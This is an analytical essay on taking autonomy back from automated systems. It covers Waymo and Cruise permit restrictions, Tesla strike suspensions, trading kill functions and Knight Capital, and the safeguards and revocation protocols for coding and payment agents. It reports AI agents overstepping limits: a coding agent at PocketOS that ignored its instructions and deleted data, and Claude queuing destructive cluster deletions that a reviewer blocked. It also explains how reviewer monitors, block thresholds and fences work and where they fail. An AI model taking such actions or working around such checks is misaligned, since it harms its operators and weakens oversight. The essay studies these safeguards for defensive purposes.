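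The best approach is probably to hold vendors responsible for both safeguards, the user's approval and the vendor's own reviewer. Whoever runs a check should be responsible for the failures it knows about and could reasonably fix. A vendor that replaces the user's approval with its own reviewer has taken over the job of checking, so it should be responsible when the reviewer does that job badly. But a vendor that keeps asking for approvals it knows people don't read shouldn't escape responsibility just because it never raised the level of autonomy. A careful programmer who lost a real protection when the default changed would have the strongest claim.

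Habit is the hardest case for the original principle, because no one decided to raise the level. The programmer whose permissions accumulated over a week made each choice herself, so she should bear some responsibility. But her employer could have looked at the whole list of rules, and the vendor could have noticed that she was approving everything within a second. McGee's 23 strikeouts are the same kind of record. A party that can see the drift and does nothing should share the responsibility, in proportion to how clear the record is and how easily the party can step in.

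This could encourage companies not to look, since a vendor that keeps no records can't be accused of ignoring them. The duty would therefore have to include basic record-keeping, as it already does for trading firms. Those records would reduce privacy, and few programmers want their employer timing every click.

When an AI system overreaches, it raises its own level of autonomy, but it can't pay compensation or lose a license. Responsibility then has to go to the people and companies that determined how far the overreach could get. At PocketOS, Crane would bear some of it for leaving the token in a file, Railway for a process that made the token easy to create, and Cursor and Anthropic because their agent didn't follow its instructions. Contracts and courts would determine the exact shares.

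The table sets current law and contracts beside the wider responsibility argued for here.

| Step | Who mainly answers now | Who else should answer |
|---|---|---|
| A driver supervises a Level 2 car | Driver, with a share for the maker if a defect contributed | Maker, if it has a record of the driver's inattention |
| A car drives itself with a user in the seat (UK, once in force) | Authorized company | User, for tampering or being unfit to drive |
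| The user ignores a request to take over (UK, once in force) | User, after the deadline | Company, if the car doesn't deal with it safely |
| A car drives with nobody in charge | Manufacturer or operator | Permit office, by explaining its approval |
| An algorithm trades, at any level | Trading firm, and the broker for its market access controls | Named designers and managers, inside the firm |
| A user approves each of a coding agent's actions | User or employer | Vendor, if it knows people don't read the prompts |
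| A vendor's default raises the level | User or employer, under the vendor's terms | Vendor, for its reviewer's failures |
| Habit raises the level | User or employer | Anyone who could see the pattern and step in |
| An administrator authorizes a higher level | The administrator's company | Administrator, by explaining the decision internally |
| An agent overreaches | The company using it, which can't blame the AI's autonomy in California | Vendor, and whoever issued or stored excessive credentials |

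## Taking autonomy back

Holding someone liable for an AI system's mistake doesn't stop the system from making another, so somebody has to take back some of its autonomy. A person or an office can revoke a grant, or the system can drop to a lower level automatically when triggered. In either case, it matters how quickly the withdrawal takes effect, how much autonomy it removes at once, and what has to happen before that autonomy is restored.

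### Waymo's freeways

Waymo restricted its own robotaxis before California did. In mid-April 2026, its robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones, so a safety committee at the company limited freeway driving in that city. On May 18, seven more robotaxis entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day.

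According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the defect was that a Waymo car could enter a construction zone and "drive at speed" there because it hadn't recognized the zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software. Its cars began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

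The fix didn't last, and the DMV based its case on two incidents in early November. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

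On November 11, the DMV removed every freeway in the state from Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. It also continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway operations are back at the first stage of California's permit system.

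The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. That was sensible, since a fault in shared software is present in every state where the cars use it.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) describes the conditions for Waymo's return to the freeways. Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action and provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then review the measures and decide whether to lift the restriction. The restriction has no end date, so it won't lapse if Waymo does nothing.

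These conditions contain no numbers, which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion. Suppose one freeway construction zone in 1,000 had led to an incursion before a new fix. Waymo would need to drive through about 3,000 zones without an incursion to be reasonably confident that the fix had lowered that rate. A few weeks of ordinary freeway driving might include very few construction zones, so the company would have to look for them.

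On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes and the other cars that didn't stay stopped when police used hand signals. Waymo said it was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The freeway pause was still in force on November 30, when Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) appeared.

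It isn't clear whether Waymo's latest software change had already failed when the DMV acted. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) reports at least eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, citing the federal recall notice. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, but according to Wilkins, three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. If these are the three cars near Burlingame, the November 5 date for that incident is wrong and the update didn't prevent it. If the date is right, Waymo may have made the update in response to the incident.

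Waymo points out that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also says that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers. Even if both claims are true, the DMV could justifiably impose the restriction before anyone was hurt, because road workers standing behind cones have little protection if a car drives in at speed.

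### Cruise's permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost much more at once. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the California DMV immediately suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. The suspension applied to every street in the state, though Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations across the country.

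The severity of the injury explains only part of the difference from Waymo. The DMV also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company first showed them video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said at the time that it had shown them everything, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

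If driverless cars have a fault with construction zones, a regulator has a reason to bar them from the roads where the fault is most dangerous. Dishonesty by the company is harder to contain, because officials rely on the company's own reports for every street. Once they stop trusting those reports, they have little basis for leaving any driverless permit in place.

Cruise never resumed its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

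### What California can now restrict

Before the October crash, the DMV had tried the milder step of asking Cruise to halve its fleet. It made the request in August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 expressly allow it to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, so the DMV can match the restriction to the fault. If a company's cameras fail in fog, the DMV can forbid its cars from driving in fog. If the cars brake too late on fast roads, the DMV can lower their top speed.

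A fleet limit reduces the total number of incidents without making any single trip safer. If 1,000 cars cause ten incidents a month, cutting the fleet to 200 should reduce that to about two. A limit makes most sense when officials don't yet know what is causing the incidents, or when stranded cars are blocking streets.

Narrow restrictions are easier to impose, since a regulator may hesitate to cancel half a million rides a week over a problem on one kind of road. But they depend on diagnosing the problem correctly. If Waymo's cars misread closed lanes because they are poor at interpreting temporary instructions from people, similar trouble could appear on city streets. The recall over police hand signals is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

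The same rules let local emergency officials withdraw autonomy much faster. During a fire, for example, they can send a company an electronic order closing an area to its cars, without anyone having to establish that the cars did anything wrong. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, and the cars can return when the incident ends.

### Tesla's strikes

A carmaker can also withdraw a feature from an individual driver. With a Level 2 system, this is usually because the driver has stopped supervising it.

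In 2019, George McGee could end an Autopilot lockout by pulling over and shifting into Park. After the December 2023 recall, Tesla added a longer suspension. If a driver ignores several warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the trip and records a strike. Five strikes, or three in a car without a camera facing the driver, make the feature unavailable for about a week. Drivers don't get a strike for switching it off themselves. Tesla later began removing a strike for each week of use without a new one.

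Under the five-strike rule, McGee's 23 strikeouts would have meant four suspensions, assuming the count restarted each time and no strikes expired. He would have noticed those suspensions, but he could hardly have noticed a penalty that ended when he pulled over.

The feature returns automatically when the week ends. The suspension works as a penalty because the driver doesn't have to pass a test or show any change in behavior, whereas the DMV's freeway restriction lasts until the company produces evidence. A penalty may be enough for someone who was just careless. But the IIHS studies found that drivers learn the minimum response needed to avoid alerts, and a suspension could teach them to do this more reliably. Tesla has also counted strikes from anyone who drives the car, so one person can lose the feature because of another's inattention.

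### Kill functions, halts and lost connections

Trading firms need to be able to stop an algorithm in seconds, without first settling whose fault the problem is. Article 12 of the EU's regulation on algorithmic trading requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm.

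The regulation also requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill function or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. This matters because the trader who launched an algorithm may be the person least willing to stop it.

A kill function doesn't reverse completed trades, such as the $1.4 billion of shares Citigroup had sold before its trader canceled the rest. It also does little if the algorithm can send new orders a moment later, so the firm has to stop the program or block its access as well.

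If a firm can't stop its own orders, the trading venue can. EU rules require venues to have their own kill function, which they use when, for example, a member has technical trouble and asks for help. Many exchanges also offer cancellation on disconnection. The firm's computer and the exchange send each other regular signals, and if the connection drops, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders so that the firm doesn't leave old prices on a market it can't see. Some exchanges cancel only orders that expire the same day, so longer-lasting orders may remain.

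Trading halts stop everyone from trading. In the United States, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., share trading stops across the country for 15 minutes. The same happens if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Separate limits can pause trading in a single stock for five minutes. A halt gives people time to look for the problem, but trading resumes on a timetable, without a finding that any algorithm is now safe, so a broken program can start again.

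### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest US trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff couldn't work out how to stop its software. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm reconstructs what happened:

1. Knight prepared new code for its order router, which ran on eight servers. The code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. It also reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
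2. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.
3. When the market opened, customers' orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The function was meant to stop once an order was filled, but Knight had moved the part that counted filled shares in 2005 and hadn't retested Power Peg afterwards. It kept sending orders.
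4. To fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion by mistake. Losses averaged $10 million a minute, so a shutdown after five minutes might have limited them to about $50 million.

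The missed server caused the failure, but the SEC's findings mainly concern missing safeguards. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. Knight also had no written procedures for responding to such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

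Knight's attempted repair shows the risk of diagnosing a live system before stopping it. Removing the newest code was a reasonable guess, but it made the problem worse. If Knight had disconnected the router first, a wrong guess would only have delayed the fix. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under Rule 15c3-5.

The EU now requires firms to be able to trace each order to an algorithm. That rule would probably have helped Knight find the source of the problem. A working position limit would have helped more, because it wouldn't have required anyone to understand the problem.

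### When a coding agent drops back to manual approval

Coding agents have a milder automatic safeguard. If Claude Code's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approvals. Repeated blocks probably mean that the agent is stuck or that the reviewer has misunderstood the job, and a person should look in either case.

False alarms alone will rarely trigger this. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test. At that rate, an agent would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks. Three mistaken blocks in a row are more likely than they would be if errors were independent, because an agent that tries nearly the same harmless command three times may well be blocked each time. Still, most sessions never come close to either limit. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about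 10% of sessions include any blocks, according to Anthropic.

The trigger measures persistence but not severity. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode caught the commands, but the trigger counts a block like this the same as a block on a stray web request. Actions that the reviewer wrongly allows don't count at all. It would make sense to also bring in a person after a single very serious attempt.

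According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, a user can return a session to auto mode simply by approving the action in the prompt. This is convenient when the reviewer was wrong, but it makes the safeguard depend on the sort of prompt that users approve 97% of the time. When nobody is present to answer, as in a scheduled job, repeated blocks end the session instead, which is safer.

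Users have firmer ways to take autonomy back. A programmer who has seen an agent overwrite a shared branch can permanently forbid that command with a deny rule, which holds in every mode. Auto mode also has separate "hard denies," which are actions the reviewer is designed never to approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets or code to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can add its own prohibitions to the list.

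Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one covering Python, because they would let commands skip the reviewer. The rules return when the user leaves auto mode, so anyone who wants to revoke such a permission has to delete the rule.

### Why stopping an agent may not stop its work

Changing a session's mode affects the agent in that session, but a long-running agent may also have started other agents, queued jobs or scheduled work on other companies' computers. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) examines what it takes to be sure that none of these can still act.

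Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers. By three in the afternoon, the agent has given the bank 40 payments to release at five, scheduled a nightly job and started a subagent that runs at another firm with its own access token. A manager then notices that the account numbers are wrong. She can try to stop the agent in several ways, but none deals with everything it has started.

| What the manager does | What she then knows | What may still act |
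|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | The service received her request and may have tried to stop | The subagent and the 40 payments |
| Closes the agent's program | That program has ended | The nightly job, the subagent and the payments |
| Revokes the agent's access token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | The subagent's own token and payments the bank has already accepted |

Even doing all three might not stop the payments. Zhu and Wang note that common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another treat cancellation as a request. This is partly justified, because a remote service may have passed the point where it can stop.

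Shutting down everything the agent touched isn't a good answer either, because the subagent might also be doing legitimate work for a second manager. Shutting the subagent down would stop that work, but if the company leaves it running, it might finish the first manager's canceled job.

Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore revokes the original grant and follows its consequences:

1. A central record retires the grant, so no new permission can come from it.
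2. Each service that could carry out an affected action, such as the bank, installs a "fence". From then on, it refuses any action that depends on the retired grant, at the moment when the action would take effect.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the fence went up and what it passed to other services.
4. A coordinator compares the reports to make sure that no message is still on its way between two services.

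The shared subagent may continue only if it explicitly switches to the second manager's grant, and only for work that grant covers by itself.

The coordinator returns one of three results: the old grant can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or its status is unknown. If a service doesn't reply, the status is unknown. This is a good rule, because a stop button that shows success after a timeout could leave the manager believing that the payments won't go out.

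Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 small simulated cases, and all ended as they had specified. An action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only canceled the task and in one that retired the grant without installing a fence. The action was refused in four runs that retired the grant and installed a fence, including one after a restart and one with a leftover process. A separate checking program accepted the records of all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to contain errors.

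These tests involved no real bank, cloud provider or other outside service. They support the logic of the design, and the run without a fence is evidence that a central off-switch isn't enough. They can't show that companies would install the fences, which is likely to be the main difficulty. If a service offers no way to check, block or confirm an action, the coordinator can't certify anything. The protocol also doesn't undo what happened before the fence. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so it would have finished before a fence was in place.

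### Reducing authority when its evidence no longer applies

Often a manager doesn't want to stop an agent completely. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that reduces an agent's authority when the evidence behind it weakens and restores it when the evidence recovers. The agent's authority never exceeds a ceiling set by the user, much like the one Zhang and Zhang propose.

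A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it meets two conditions:

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result can be valid but not apply to the current situation. For example, Waymo's record on city streets doesn't apply once a car enters a freeway.

Shajari's main example is a trading agent that a firm has tested in calm markets and allows to trade alone. Then prices start to swing violently. The agent, its software and the firm's policy haven't changed, but the agent now faces conditions the tests didn't cover. The system might lower the agent's position limits, which narrows the scope, or require a person to approve each trade, which lowers the level. It could also restrict the agent to recommending trades.

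The reduction has to apply to orders already in a queue. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. Suppose the agent gets approval for a €50,000 order under version 41, and while the order is queued, the market becomes unstable. The limit drops to €10,000 and the version becomes 42. The gateway to the broker then rejects the order because it carries the old version number. The agent can apply again, but only under the new limit.

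Shajari ran scenario tests with a trading setup and a simulated broker to check whether the system reduced authority when evidence lapsed, restored it later, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. Shajari presents the tests as evidence that the implementation works in one field, and doesn't claim that it prevents harmful behavior in general.

The harder part is knowing which evidence depends on which conditions. The system follows links that people have declared in advance, such as one between a test result and a range of market volatility. If nobody had linked Waymo's road tests to the absence of construction zones, the software wouldn't reduce autonomy when the cones appeared. The gateway could also fail like Knight's position limit, which existed but wasn't connected to the orders.

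## Whether increases should be reversible by default

Waymo kept its freeway permission until California officials acted, and Knight Capital's router kept trading until its staff managed to stop it. Whoever grants autonomy could instead build in a way back from the start, so that every increase is reversible by default. That phrase can mean any of three rules:

- Revocation: someone can withdraw the grant at any time.
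- Lapse: the grant ends at a set time unless somebody renews it.
- Step-down: the system drops to a lower level automatically when a set trigger occurs, such as three blocked actions in a row.

The rules differ most when nobody is paying attention. A grant that lasts until someone revokes it will continue, while a grant with an end date will expire. A step-down, which reduces autonomy when a set trigger occurs, works only if someone chose a good trigger in advance.

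### What the right to revoke is worth

Economists studying land use developed the basic argument for keeping decisions reversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that would permanently destroy a natural area whose future value is uncertain. If people will learn more about that value later, preserving the area now has an extra benefit, because it keeps both choices open. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind risk. His example was a highway around Paris that threatened public forests.

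The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised for two quarters. There is a 10% chance (*p*) that the agent is unsafe in this company's setting. A safe agent earns $10,000 a quarter (*B*), and an unsafe one costs $80,000 a quarter (*L*). After the first quarter, the company knows which kind it has. Returning the work to people costs $20,000 (*c*). In thousands of dollars, the grant is worth:

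- if the company can't revoke it: 0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × (80 + 80) = 2
- if the company can revoke it: 0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × (80 + 20) = 8

The right to revoke therefore adds 6. In general, it adds *p*(*L* − *c*), the chance of needing it times what it saves in the second quarter.

Reversibility also makes more grants worthwhile. If the company can't withdraw autonomy, the grant loses money on average once the chance that the agent is unsafe passes 11%. Being able to withdraw it raises that threshold to nearly 17%.

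The example overstates the value of revocation because it assumes that one quarter is enough to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, when rare failures can take years to show up. The company also loses the first $80,000 either way, so revocation doesn't protect against a mistake that is ruinous the first time. Nobody knows *p* for a real agent. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the economic argument for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

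None of this justifies making a grant irrevocable. The right to revoke imposes little burden when nobody uses it, so every grant should include it. The right should also cover any work the agent has already queued or passed to other agents.

### When a lapse is worth the trouble

The right to revoke is only worth 6 if somebody uses it. The manager who approved the agent may have left, or the losses may be spread over so many small incidents that nobody adds them up. Suppose there is a 50% chance (*q*) that nobody would act without a reminder. The grant is then worth 5 instead of 8. An end date that forces a review recovers the difference:

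*pq*(*L* − *c*) = 0.1 × 0.5 × (80 − 20) = 3

The company has to pay for the review even if the agent is safe, so the lapse saves money only if the review costs less than $3,000. That is enough for a few people to spend a day on the agent's record. But if an unsafe agent cost only $22,000 a quarter, the review would be worth just $100. Lapses therefore make sense for high-stakes grants and for grants that people are likely to forget.

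How long a grant of autonomy should last before it is reviewed depends on the grant. A broker's discretion over the time and price of an order normally ends with the business day, which suits a single purchase. A standing grant needs to last longer so that the reviewer has something new to look at.

Waymo has argued against end dates in a related setting. In January 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission was considering whether exemptions from some of its rules for passenger carriers should need yearly confirmation. Waymo (2026) replied that it saw no reason for them to expire unless its service had changed enough to undermine the original justification.

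The point about paperwork is fair, and it is a reason to tie renewal to events, such as a new model or a new kind of work. But somebody has to notice the event, and a company can easily miss a change that is gradual or that happens outside it, such as a new style of roadworks. A sensible compromise is to require renewal after any major change and to set a distant end date in case everyone misses one.

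### When a step-down is worth the false alarms

A trigger can act during the first quarter, before the company's normal review. If it stops an unsafe agent halfway through the quarter, the first loss falls from 80 to 40, which saves 0.1 × 40 = 4 on average.

The trigger may also stop safe agents. Each false alarm costs 5 in lost earnings and 20 to hand the work back to humans, so the trigger is worthwhile only if it stops fewer than about 18% of safe agents. If handing the work back cost 5 instead of 20, the trigger would be worthwhile even if it stopped up to 44% of them. A company that lowers this cost can therefore use a more sensitive trigger.

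Much therefore depends on *c*, the burden of handing work back. Most practical objections to reversibility are, in effect, that this burden is greater than it looks.

### Handing control back to a driver

Handovers are a known danger in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about 260 feet. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

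The slowest result came from a test with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were probably taking their time. Other differences matter more for safety:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
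| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The size of some effects is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request saved 0.58 seconds compared with no request, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a 64.7% reduction from alerts.

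A warning based on the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers, because some take far longer than most. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning left drivers an average of 6 seconds after they had begun to take control. But drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin.

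In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For the five seconds before and after the switch-off, Wang and Zhou compared the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit if neither changed speed. The lowest value came after the switch-off in 78.5% of cases. When the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds.

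These figures don't establish that the handovers caused the danger. Drivers tend to take over because a gap is shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. Drivers had often seen the problem already, since in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering they began to act before the system disengaged. A driver who is watching a film when the handover comes may do worse.

This evidence is a strong argument against step-downs that return a moving car to an unprepared person. It hardly applies to revoking autonomy or letting it lapse, which can usually wait until the car is parked. For urgent cases, the better design is a car that can reach a safe stop by itself.

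When a grant of autonomy expires, the system should start no new jobs but continue its current one until it can stop safely. If a coding agent's permission runs out at midnight while it is moving customer records between two databases, an abrupt stop could leave half the records in each. A manager who revokes the grant because the agent is corrupting the records should still be able to stop it at once.

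### Keeping people able to do the work

Handing work back is also harder if people have forgotten how to do it. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, a team led by NASA's Stephen Casner had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practiced. But they had become less proficient at some of the thinking involved, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015).

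*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual control. When 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training. But the study compared different pilots and didn't track whether individual pilots' skills faded over time.

Medicine offers a more direct test, because hospitals can take an AI system away and see how doctors do without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel). The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the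 three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

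| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors did better with the software, but after adjustment for differences such as patients' age, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

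In both studies, the doctors kept doing the examinations themselves, with the software as an additional check. An agent that does a whole job leaves people much less practice. A programmer who hasn't deployed anything for a year can still type the commands, but may not remember which service to stop first.

In the two-quarter example, suppose this raises the cost of handing work back from 20 to 70. The right to revoke is then worth 1 instead of 6. The company could still switch the agent off, but it would gain little. That is a reason to have people do some of the work regularly, and to review a new grant while they still remember how. People would need the same skills even if the grant were permanent, because the agent can fail or its vendor can have an outage.

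### When a whole fleet needs help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Each request slightly reduces the car's autonomy, because the car waits for a person to make one decision.

The cars handled most of the intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's January filing reports no notable problems in the first hours after lights began to fail around noon. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars stopping in the middle of intersections, forcing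 other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the state's definition, a car couldn't continue without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently counted stops as cars.

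The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

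Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes, even if every assistant had been free to help.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It can now mark an area as having a power outage, so that cars there ask less often, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. So after too many cars stepped down to asking for confirmation at once, Waymo responded partly by raising their level of autonomy. That seems reasonable for dark traffic lights, which the cars mostly handled well, but it won't help with the next unfamiliar problem that affects every car at once.

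A company that staffs for an average day can be short of people when a shared cause sets off every trigger within an hour. It therefore needs a lower autonomy level that doesn't require a person to respond, such as parking out of traffic. It should also limit how many cars it runs for each assistant on duty. Lapses are easier to manage because the company can spread the renewal dates over the year.

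Coding agents could fail in a similar way. If a faulty update made an automated reviewer block harmless commands, thousands of sessions might return to manual approval at once. Users would then get many approval prompts when they no longer expected any.

### Trades left half finished

Stopping a trading algorithm can leave a firm with only half of a trade. Suppose a firm uses an algorithm to bet that one bank's shares will do better than another's. The algorithm buys €1 million of shares in the first bank and is then due to sell €1 million of borrowed shares in the second, so that a general fall in bank shares won't matter much. If a kill function stops it after the purchase and all bank shares fall by 3%, the firm loses €30,000 that the other half of the trade would have roughly offset.

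A better step-down would let the algorithm reduce positions but not open new ones. Shajari's system allows changes that narrow some permissions while widening others, so a firm could remove the algorithm's right to open positions while raising the limit on orders that close them.

An algorithm can be left to close its own positions only if its record of them is still accurate. Knight's router no longer had an accurate count of the shares it had already bought for customers, so nobody should have trusted it to sell them. In such a case the firm has to stop everything and have people close the positions. It should decide beforehand who will do that, and keep the algorithm's position limits low enough for those people to manage.

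### Renewals that nobody reads

A renewal request is another prompt, and approval fatigue could easily lead people to approve it without checking. In the two-quarter example, the lapse was worth 3, or $3,000, because the review always caught an unsafe agent. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. A review that caught unsafe agents at that rate would be worth about $400 and might well cost more.

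Phones offer a way around this, because a permission can end without anyone reading a request. In Android 11, Google introduced a feature that resets an app's permissions if the user hasn't used the app for a few months (Google, 2021). It covers permissions the app has to request through a prompt, so the app must ask again when the user returns to it. In December 2021, Google began extending the feature to phones running Android 6 or later. It is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or newer, and users can turn it on for some older ones.

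9to5Google reports that the reset doesn't apply to some apps that companies use to manage devices or to permissions fixed by a company's policy. Developers can also ask users to turn it off for their app. Google's design is evidence that expiry after disuse is practical on a very large scale, but the size of the benefit is unknown, since there seem to be no public measurements of how many unwanted permissions the feature has removed or how often people grant them again without thinking.

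Making permissions expire when unused would also suit the forgotten credentials that coding agents find. If nobody had used the access token at PocketOS for months, it might have expired before the agent found it. But expiry after disuse wouldn't help with a rule that lets an agent run any Python script, because the agent may use that permission every day.

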